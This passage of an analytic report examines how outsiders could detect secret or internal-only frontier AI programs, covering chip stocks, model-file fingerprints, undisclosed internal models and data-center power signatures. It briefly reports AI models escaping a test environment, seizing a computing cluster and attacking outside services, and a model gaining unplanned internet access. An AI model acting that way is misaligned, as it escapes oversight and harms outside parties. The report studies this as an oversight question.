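The company's total chip stock is more uncertain. Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, about 24 times as many as in V3's cluster. They thought these included about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that High-Flyer shared the stock. They estimated server spending at $1.6 billion. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* cites unnamed experts who also thought the earlier work could have cost more than $1 billion. Amodei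 repeated the 50,000 figure but said he couldn't be certain of it. He also said any H100s must have been smuggled, although Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied with the export rules.

A stock of 50,000 chips is consistent with a final training run on 2,048. DeepSeek could have used the rest for experiments, other models and serving customers, while High-Flyer used some for trading.

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% in reaction. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that six months earlier hardly anyone in the West except devoted AI professionals had heard of the company. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reports that senior officials from the Biden and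 Trump administrations and many leading AI developers said they were surprised.

People who had read the papers were less surprised. SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months, and Amodei says Anthropic took notice of V3 when it came out. Epoch AI published an explanation of DeepSeek's techniques three days before R1 appeared, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Amodei called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He argued that it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that costs were already falling about fourfold a year. As the head of a competitor that favored export controls, he had reasons to play down the achievement. But Mertens and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, far below the top of their range, which also doesn't suggest an extraordinary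 secret method.

The Cipher Brief argues that there had been signs since 2023, including flattering profiles in the Chinese press and a large new office. Many Chinese start-ups get press coverage and offices, so those would have been poor indicators. The published methods and the model itself were much better evidence.

A secret program would have published neither. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip used earlier, V3's cluster drew less than 3 megawatts, too little for its cooling equipment to stand out. An analyst who found the building but knew nothing else would have had little reason to connect it with one of the world's better models.

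### A hardware fingerprint in the model file

A published model file can reveal more than its owner intended. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends partly on how many processor cores it has. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished model. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), the researcher Will DePue used these traces to identify the chips on which several Chinese companies had started their models.

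V3 matched the H100's generation, as DeepSeek had said. Both versions of its successor, V4, matched Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which need a US license for export to China. The method's results matched the developer's statement for all 24 models that had one. DePue estimates that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips.

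The fingerprint is strong evidence about the chips that created the model's starting values, and weaker evidence that the same kind of chip did the rest of the training. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. The method also requires the model file, so it can't help with models that a company keeps for internal use.

### How methods spread

Researchers take ideas with them when they move between companies. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* examined the researchers behind five DeepSeek papers and found that nearly a quarter had some experience in the United States, and that most of those had returned to China. More than half of all the researchers had never left China to study or work, so DeepSeek can't have depended mainly on returnees bringing American methods. The data don't show whether a returning researcher brought back a company's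 secrets or had only received a good education.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its owner achieved them. Epoch AI's essay gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's abilities while using about 3% of the compute. Patel and colleagues thought some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models.

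Distillation also makes chip counts a less reliable guide to a program's capabilities, because someone else's data center has already done the most compute-intensive work. Companies can look for customers who request suspicious amounts of output, and IFP recommends that US agencies help them counter distillation. Keeping a model internal protects it more reliably, because outsiders then have no output to copy.

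A thief who copied the model file would get all the model's abilities at once. Copying a file the size of V3 takes about an hour and a half over an ordinary one-gigabit connection. A stolen description of a training method is far smaller, but the thief would still need chips and skilled staff to use it. Nobody knows how common such thefts are, because thieves have no reason to announce them and victims may never notice.

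Rivals may also find the same method themselves. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said that before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told senior US officials it was four to six months ahead. The Washington Times (2025) reports that DeepSeek caught up five months later. Google had released its own reasoning model a month before DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had not expected a Chinese company to be the one that caught up.

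OpenAI had shown these rivals that the approach worked, and press leaks had revealed the direction of its research long before the release. A program that neither publishes nor releases anything gives its rivals no such hints, so it could keep a method to itself for longer than five months. But it can't stop them from reaching the same idea on their own, and they have many more researchers looking.

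## Models that companies keep for internal use

Internal-only models are those a developer uses but has not released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some reach the public later and others never do.

### Why companies hold models back

Companies often keep a model internal because they haven't finished testing it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it.

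A company may also keep a model internal because it costs too much to run. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and use it to train the cheaper models they sell.

Sometimes a company considers a model too dangerous to sell. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company couldn't rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

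A company may also keep a model internal to preserve its advantage over competitors. If a model speeds up AI research, selling it helps competitors, who can use it directly or copy some of its abilities through distillation. Delaney and colleagues think this could make companies more reluctant to release such models.

How much outsiders hear about an internal model depends on why the company keeps it internal. A company testing a future product wants customers to know about it fairly soon. A company that withholds a model as dangerous has a motive to explain why, and the explanation also serves as advertising. But a company protecting its lead benefits most from saying nothing, so models kept internal for this reason are probably underrepresented among the publicly known cases.

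### Few new signs at the data center

A public release produces prices, independent test scores and user complaints. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal use gives outsiders no comparable signals. Internal use doesn't require a new building either, because the same chips can serve customers and employees.

If 2,000 engineers each keep 20 copies of a new model working, and a server with eight H100s can run 50 copies at once, they need 800 servers, or 6,400 chips. These chips draw about 8 megawatts, which is about 6% of the IT power at a site with 100,000 H100s and far less than the usual error in Epoch AI's estimates. The site's total power use may not rise, since the company can take the chips from other work. Heavier uses, such as having the model write training data, could occupy many more chips, but an analyst looking at the cooling towers still couldn't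 distinguish them from a busy week of customer traffic.

Internal use increases the number of people who know about the model. At the higher of Grimes's two leak rates, a secret that 5,000 employees know has about an 8% chance of leaking within six weeks.

### Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during the training of Mythos Preview suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a new model widely. Employees got an early version on February 24, 2026.

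The public found out by accident a month later, because Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of the model, where anyone could search them. Nolan (2026) first reported this in Fortune on March 26, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The draft described the model as expensive to run, not ready for general release and far ahead of any other in hacking ability. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed and that some customers were already testing it.

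The files leaked because Anthropic was preparing to announce the model, and no employee had to betray a confidence. A company with no plans to release a model would have no reason to prepare an announcement, so the quick discovery is weak evidence that outsiders would find out about a model its owner meant to keep internal.

On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and published detailed test results. It gave access only to a limited group of partners, mainly to protect important software, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests, so outsiders no longer had to rely only on Anthropic's description. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up over previous frontier models, with significant improvement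 on multi-step simulated attacks.

On June 9, Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, introduced Fable 5 as a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and remained available only to selected users. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained.

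### What outsiders could establish about Mythos

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two days after the June release, checked the company's claims against the public evidence. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

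The gap may have been smaller when employees first used the model. Epoch AI found that an early internal version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only two to three months ahead of the trend. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with this early version, and they were right about that version.

It was harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

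The review is a good check on Anthropic's main claim, though not a fully independent one, because the index includes scores from the company's own tests. It also depended on government testers, security firms and benchmark developers being able to try Mythos Preview or obtain results for it. Outsiders have no results to put in the index for a model that only employees can use.

### A stronger model with no planned release

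Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, in a risk report on August 14. Axios reports that employees use it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks it carries out on its own, and that the company has no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory model versions it never intends to sell.

Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Outsiders can't check this, and Anthropic itself is unsure because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. The information was also about a month old, since the report covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

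Unreleased models sometimes leave traces outside the company. IFP describes a July 2026 incident in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Victims can find evidence of such an attack in their own records, but those records may not show whose model it was or what else it can do.

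### Two proofs

Outsiders can check a published mathematical proof without access to the model that produced it, so the company can't inflate the result.

On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Outsiders learned of the result from OpenAI and could confirm it quickly because a computer can check the proof.

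The effort would have been almost impossible to notice from outside. If one eight-chip server can run 50 agents, 10,000 agents need 1,600 H100s and about 2 megawatts. Even if each agent had its own server, the 80,000 chips would draw about 104 megawatts of IT power, or 135 megawatts for the whole facility. Epoch AI estimates that one building at OpenAI's Abilene site can supply that much.

It is less clear how much credit the agents deserve. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof still shows the agents could carry out a very difficult argument, but it is weaker evidence that they could have found the approach unaided.

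Anthropic's result of December 2 concerns the decades-old invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Anthropic's five-page paper proves with a counterexample that the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), in the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument. Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

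Outsiders know of at least one difficult problem that this internal model can solve. They don't know how far ahead it is of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released to customers in November. If the public model solved the same problem now, that would prove little, because the solution is on the internet. A proof also doesn't show when the company first had a model capable of finding it, and a secretive company could leave the proof unpublished.

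### A pause that OpenAI disclosed

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Outsiders could hardly have detected the pause on their own. Someone watching the power supply might have seen a dip, but maintenance could have caused the same thing, and there might have been no dip if OpenAI had given the chips other work.

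It was the company's second pause in two months. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that on August 18 OpenAI had announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This sensible precaution also makes an unreleased model less likely to leave traces on other people's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July. The company also requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release, so a model can be secret from most employees.

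The disclosure is useful evidence that such incidents happen, but it doesn't help much in estimating how often, because the company decides which ones to describe and when.

### How long models stay inside

Of the 2026 cases, only Mythos Preview has a published date for the start of internal use.

| What outsiders got | Date in 2026 | Source | Time since staff began using the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
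| News that Mythos Preview existed | March 26 | Leaked files | 30 days |
| Test results for Mythos Preview | April 7 | Anthropic | 42 days |
| General access to a model of the same class | June 9 | Anthropic | 105 days |
| News that Model 2 existed | August 14 | Anthropic | Unknown, probably at least 30 days |
| The Navier–Stokes proof | September 8 | OpenAI | Unknown |
| The invariant subspace proof | December 2 | Anthropic | Unknown |

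Estimates for other models are rough. Epoch AI says weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney wrote in 2025 that OpenAI would hold back a model with gold-medal skills in mathematics for months. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4's pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, ended about seven months before release.

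Delaney and colleagues believe the internal period has shortened since GPT-4, but their comparison with GPT-5 doesn't establish this. They cite three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5, which is only how long the outside testers at METR had access before the release. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may have used the model internally for much longer.

Most of these cases fall within a range of one to seven months. That range would be a poor guide to internal-only models in general, because the cases can't include models that their owners never mentioned. Grimes's leak rates have the same problem.

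### Apollo Research's argument

The main analysis of internal deployment is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research. It argues that the most advanced AI systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them.

In its summary, Apollo Research describes research talent as an AI company's most valuable and scarce resource. If a model can do researchers' work, the company can use it to build a better model, which can do even more of that work. A company that expects the winner of the race to take everything may therefore value the model more as a researcher than as a product. Keeping the model internal also hides the work from competitors and regulators. Apollo worries that a model with harmful aims could corrupt the systems it helps to build, or that a company could gain enormous power before anyone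 noticed.

Apollo supports its case with a review of existing laws, lessons from other industries and illustrative scenarios. These help explain why a company might keep its best model internal and what could go wrong, but they don't measure how often companies do it. The interview study offers some support, but it records predictions from a small group. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models internal and four expected a public release.

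Apollo's definition of internal deployment covers only systems that are available exclusively to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that the definition should instead depend on the work a model does. A model that writes training code or runs safety tests can do serious damage inside a company even if the public can use it too. This is a fair point about safety, but exclusive access is still the main obstacle to finding out what a company has achieved, because anyone can test a released model.

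A more serious objection is that companies need money, because frontier AI costs billions of dollars, and customers will pay more for better models. The interviewees also expected leaks and a culture of boasting to make capabilities public. The record so far mostly supports this objection. Anthropic had a strong safety reason to withhold Mythos Preview, but it sold a model of the same class fifteen weeks after its staff began using the first version. GPT-5.5 was close behind, so Anthropic might have lost customers if it had waited longer.

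But a company can keep its best model and still make money by selling a cheaper one trained on the best model's output. Anthropic has sold one model while its staff used a stronger one, though the difference between the two, Fable 5 and Model 2, appears modest. Apollo was right that companies would keep some of their best models for internal use, but there is no public evidence yet of a large and lasting gap between those models and the ones they sell.

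The capability gap between internal and public models could grow even if companies kept releasing models as quickly as they do now. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, an internal model fifteen weeks ahead of the public one can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long. If AI-run research shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make them about eleven times as long. IFP reports that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that the Mythos models had started a steeper trend.

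## What visible computing capacity says about purpose and capability

Outsiders usually learn about an internal model from the company that built it. If the company says nothing, they can try to work out what the model might do from the size of the data center that trained it. The first step is a multiplication:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time × share of the chips in the run

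Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and all of them work on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP

The analyst can estimate only the number of chips from outside, and has to assume the rest. The figure of 10^15 FLOP per second is an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use. Utilization may also be lower than 40%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% utilization for the main stages of training, which would give between 1.3 × 10^26 and 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

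The share of chips used in the run and the quality of the training method matter much more. Each result in the table is the compute that a developer using publicly known methods would need to train an equally good model.

| Share of chips in the run | Method a third as efficient as public ones | Equally efficient | Ten times as efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^27 |
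| 50% | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

The largest figure is 300 times the smallest. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, a 300-fold difference equals about 2.3 years of progress. So even an analyst with a perfect chip count might not be able to tell a leading model from one more than two years behind it. The extremes are less likely than the middle of the table, but the table also leaves out errors in the chip count and in the length of the run.

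### How much of the capacity goes into one model

Companies spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, data generation and models that the companies never released. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on running models in 2024, so final runs took about 7% of its total compute budget.

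These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably accounted for a larger share of the calculations, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. A company's average is also a poor guide to what a particular site does, because the company may devote one campus to a single model for three months and do everything else elsewhere. Other sites run many jobs, and according to *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026), jobs typically occupy blocks of machines for hours to days before others replace them.

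A secret program might have no customers and could borrow ideas that other developers have already tested. It could then put a much larger share of its chips into one run than OpenAI's 7%. An analyst who assumed 7% for such a program would underestimate its largest possible run by a factor of about 14.

### A campus in Malaysia with no known tenant

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents and 473 megawatts of IT power. The campus is the fifth-largest AI data center by power that Epoch AI knows of, but the group lists the chips' owner as unknown.

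The construction dates still limit what anyone could have trained there. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 34,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, 282,000 from January 2026 and 584,000 from October. At 40% utilization, all its chips could have performed about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP by late January 2026 and 4 × 10^27 by early December. No model trained there by those dates could have used more compute, unless Epoch AI is wrong about the chips or dates. Any one model could have used far less, since dozens of tenants might be using the campus to run chatbots.

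Even knowing who owns the chips wouldn't tell an observer who uses them. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI rents its capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses OpenAI's own figures for OpenAI's total capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later. An unknown tenant may not be a frontier developer. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although their share of the very largest sites may be higher.

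Reporters identified ByteDance as another tenant in Malaysia. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese company was obtaining the 36,000 chips through a cloud provider called Aolani Cloud. By Epoch AI's usual ratios, they need about 63 megawatts of IT power. The report doesn't claim that they were all at Nusajaya, but if they were, they would account for about an eighth of the campus.

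A rental contract, a lender's file or an export license application could identify a tenant, though satellite images can't. Because of the customer checks the United States introduced in November 2026, governments may learn some tenants' names long before the public does. An analyst who knew the tenant could infer much more about a hall's likely use, since an online retailer and a frontier AI laboratory might rent identical halls.

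### How training and serving differ in power use

Training makes a site's power use rise and fall regularly because the chips have to wait for one another. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes this cycle using data from large production jobs. In each step, every chip processes its share of the data at close to full power. The chips then combine their results so that they all have the same updated model, and during this exchange their power use can drop almost to idle. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

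In a large job, these swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the example that Choukse and colleagues analyzed, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three every second. Longer dips occur when the system saves a copy of the model. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says power drops steeply during these saves and rises sharply again tens of seconds later.

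When chips serve customers, by contrast, their power use rises and falls at different times, because requests arrive at different times and each group of chips works through its own batch. Most of the variations therefore cancel out. If 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kilowatt, the site's demand varies by 10 megawatts when they move in lockstep, but only by about 100 kilowatts when they vary independently, because the combined variation then grows with the square root of the number of servers.

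Estimates differ on how much a cluster's power use swings during training. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80% to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models a typical drop of about 30%. Even that would be roughly 39 megawatts at a site with 130 megawatts of IT power, if one job used every chip.

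An observer needs fast measurements to detect this rhythm. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) notes that training looks like a large, fairly steady industrial load in hourly data, so an electricity bill or an hourly utility record would not reveal the rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulated a meter for a whole facility and found that it would need at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

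The detection method in that study cuts five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces, finds the frequencies in each piece, and looks for one strong frequency that drifts slowly from piece to piece. The method allows for drift because a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs when the frequency was steady, but only 59% when it drifted modestly. The tracking method detected at least 96% even with a large drift, as long as the operator wasn't trying to hide the run.

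The threshold allowed a false alarm in 1% of five-minute windows, or about three a day at a site with no large training run. The study therefore combined evidence from many windows before declaring that a site was training. It used only simulated data, and its model of serving has not been checked against real measurements, so the detection rates may not hold at a real site. Regular industrial processes and some AI work other than training, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, can also produce a similar rhythm.

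### Measurements from outside the fence

The meter in the simulation belongs to an inspector. An outsider without permission to install one would have to measure the power swings elsewhere on the grid. This is physically possible because the same sudden changes reach the substation and the site's grid connection, as *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* cites grid-monitoring reports that linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz.

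A utility can therefore tell much better than a satellite company whether a large site is training a model. A foreign agency would need the utility's data or its own instrument on the local grid. Choukse and colleagues warn that the swings can make lights flicker, which suggests that a sensor some distance from the site could pick them up. Tracing them to one building would be harder in an industrial district. A grid reliability official in Texas has compared AI data centers with steel mills, because both produce very fast, very large changes in demand.

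A site with a smooth power curve may still be training AI models. Utilities dislike the power swings that training causes, which can damage generators and destabilize the grid, so operators have reasons other than secrecy to remove them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software completely eliminated the swings on one large training cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the company has used similar software on real training jobs. An operator can also disrupt the rhythm of the swings to hide it, although the most effective methods in simulation made training much less efficient.

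If a site smooths its power draw with batteries, inspectors could put a meter between the batteries and the chips. An outsider can't do this. The smoothing equipment is also a poor indicator of a secret program because so many openly run programs use it.

Another clue is how close a site comes to its maximum power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, whereas serving left about 21%. An operator with accurate meters could use this difference to tell training from serving, but an outsider could not if their estimate of the site's capacity might be wrong by a factor of 1.4.

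Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving. Reasoning models learn partly by trial and error, and Denain and Wu note that this stage consists largely of running the model. Its power use may therefore look more like serving for much of the time. A method that detects only the lockstep stage could miss a program that uses most of its compute to teach an existing model to reason.

### What the network can and cannot show

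Training also requires a different network from serving. All the chips in a large run have to exchange results after every step, so developers put them close together and connect them with very fast links. A site that serves customers can split its chips into thousands of separate groups, each running its own copy of the model, so it depends more on its internet connection than on links between distant halls.

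An inspector who found fast links joining 100,000 chips would know that the site could support a very large training run, but not whether one had taken place, because the same network can also be used to serve customers. Finding only slow connections between the data halls would be more informative, because they would make a single training run across all the halls impractical with today's usual methods.

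Satellite images rarely show whether buildings are networked together, because the links are inside buildings or underground. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center whether or not they are networked, so its total for a campus can be larger than any single run there could use. Purchase records for network switches and optical cables could help answer the question, as could information from a technician who installed them. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors tap the links and compare the traffic with what the operator has declared.

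### Why more compute may not mean a better model

OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with a rough example. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in initial training and $2 million in later training. New methods for teaching models to reason could match its performance with $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of later training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

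An analyst who ranked the two models by the compute in their final runs would have put them in the wrong order. Total capacity would have been a better guide. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and it paid for experiments that helped make the new methods work. This helps outsiders somewhat, because they can estimate a company's total capacity more easily than the size of a run. But total capacity doesn't help them assess a program that copies its methods from someone else.

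Capacity is more useful for ruling things out. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. Even with a secret tenfold gain in efficiency, its model would only match one trained with a tenth of the compute in the original example. But this limits only what the site can train. If its operators stole a better model or trained theirs on another model's output, they could have capabilities that no one would expect from the chip count.

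The chip count also limits how many copies of a model can run at once. On the earlier assumption of 50 copies per eight-chip server, 100,000 H100s could run 625,000 copies. This number doesn't depend on how much of the site the developer used for training, and a government worried about automated hacking or research might care about it as much as about the model's quality.

### The Beijing military complex

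Outsiders know that the Nusajaya site contains AI chips, though not who uses them, but they have no public evidence of AI chips at a military complex near Beijing. On January 30, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China was building the complex as a command center on about 1,500 acres southwest of the city. Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon* summarizes the report, in which US officials interpreted the site as a wartime bunker for military leaders. Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) quotes Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, who saw signs of several possible underground facilities linked by passageways.

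In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes another use. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Webster argues that the command center would justify heavy security around a hidden data center. The site also has plenty of room and a nearby lake that could supply cooling water. He concedes that his preliminary, non-specialist review found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but says a covert program would try to hide it.

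All the features that Webster lists fit a command center as well as they fit an AI program. The site's size is weak evidence of an AI program, because AI chips don't need much land. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fit into about 20,000 square meters, or a third of 1% of the complex. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* reports that experts expect the complex to replace the army's existing command center in the Western Hills, which would explain the tunnels and guards without any AI program.

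Better evidence would be something that one use requires and the other does not:

| Evidence | Command center alone | Command center with 100,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tunnels, guards and restricted access | Expected | Expected |
| Power supply | Enough for offices, bunkers and some computers | About 170 megawatts more |
| Waste heat | Modest and spread out | A constant large source, in the air or in water |
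| Deliveries | Communications and military equipment | Also AI servers and fast network links |
| Staff | Officers and communications specialists | Also people experienced in training large models |

A command center has its own computers, so a small data center there would prove little about an AI program. A 170-megawatt power supply would be much harder to explain by the center's ordinary computing needs, but it would not identify an AI program by itself. Analysts would also want to know what equipment had arrived and who worked there.

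Some invented numbers show how much each kind of evidence should count. Suppose an analyst starts with a 2% chance that the complex hides a large AI site. Tunnels and guards are equally likely whether or not the site exists, so seeing them leaves the chance at 2%. Suppose also that analysts would notice an unusually large power supply in 80% of cases if the site existed and in 10% of cases if it didn't. Finding one would raise the chance to about 14%, and a thorough search that found none would lower it to about 0.5%. If a hidden program would also conceal its power supply well, finding none should lower the estimate by less, but it wouldn't be a reason to raise the estimate above 2%.

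Babel reports that the main construction at the Beijing complex began in mid-2024. Pictures from the first year could not have ruled out an AI site because builders install the telltale cooling equipment near the end, as they did at Horinger. An above-ground data center built there on an ordinary schedule would probably have this equipment by December 2026, so recent images would be better evidence than the ones that started the speculation.

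## The Manhattan Project, the Soviet atomic program and frontier AI compared

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the 1940s, when they had to judge secret atomic programs from buildings, power lines and purchases. The United States built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret until August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Historians now know a good deal about both programs, so they can check how accurately outsiders judged them.

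An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest takes a huge plant and a lot of electricity. Nuclear reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium. The Manhattan Project made both.

### The American sites

The Manhattan Project separated uranium at Oak Ridge, in eastern Tennessee. According to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*, the army bought about 60,000 acres of farmland there in 1942. Some residents learned from notices nailed to their fence posts that they had to leave, as the Tennessee Encyclopedia recounts, and the evictions were over within a year. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the original plans were to house about 13,000 people, but grew to 40,000 or more by the summer of 1943. The Nuclear Museum puts the 1945 population at 75,000, which made Oak Ridge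 the fifth-largest city in Tennessee.

The plutonium reactors were at Hanford, in Washington State. Bill Wilcox, a former Oak Ridge chemist, recalled in a Nuclear Museum interview that the army took 500,000 acres there. A much smaller laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Wilcox says the army offered the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, the Tennessee site, but he immediately refused.

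The American Nuclear Society's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project* gives the workforce under Nichols, the army engineer in charge of building and running the plants, as about 125,000. At its peak the project cost 0.4% of US GDP in a year, or about $122 billion in today's economy, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*

### Oak Ridge's share of American electricity

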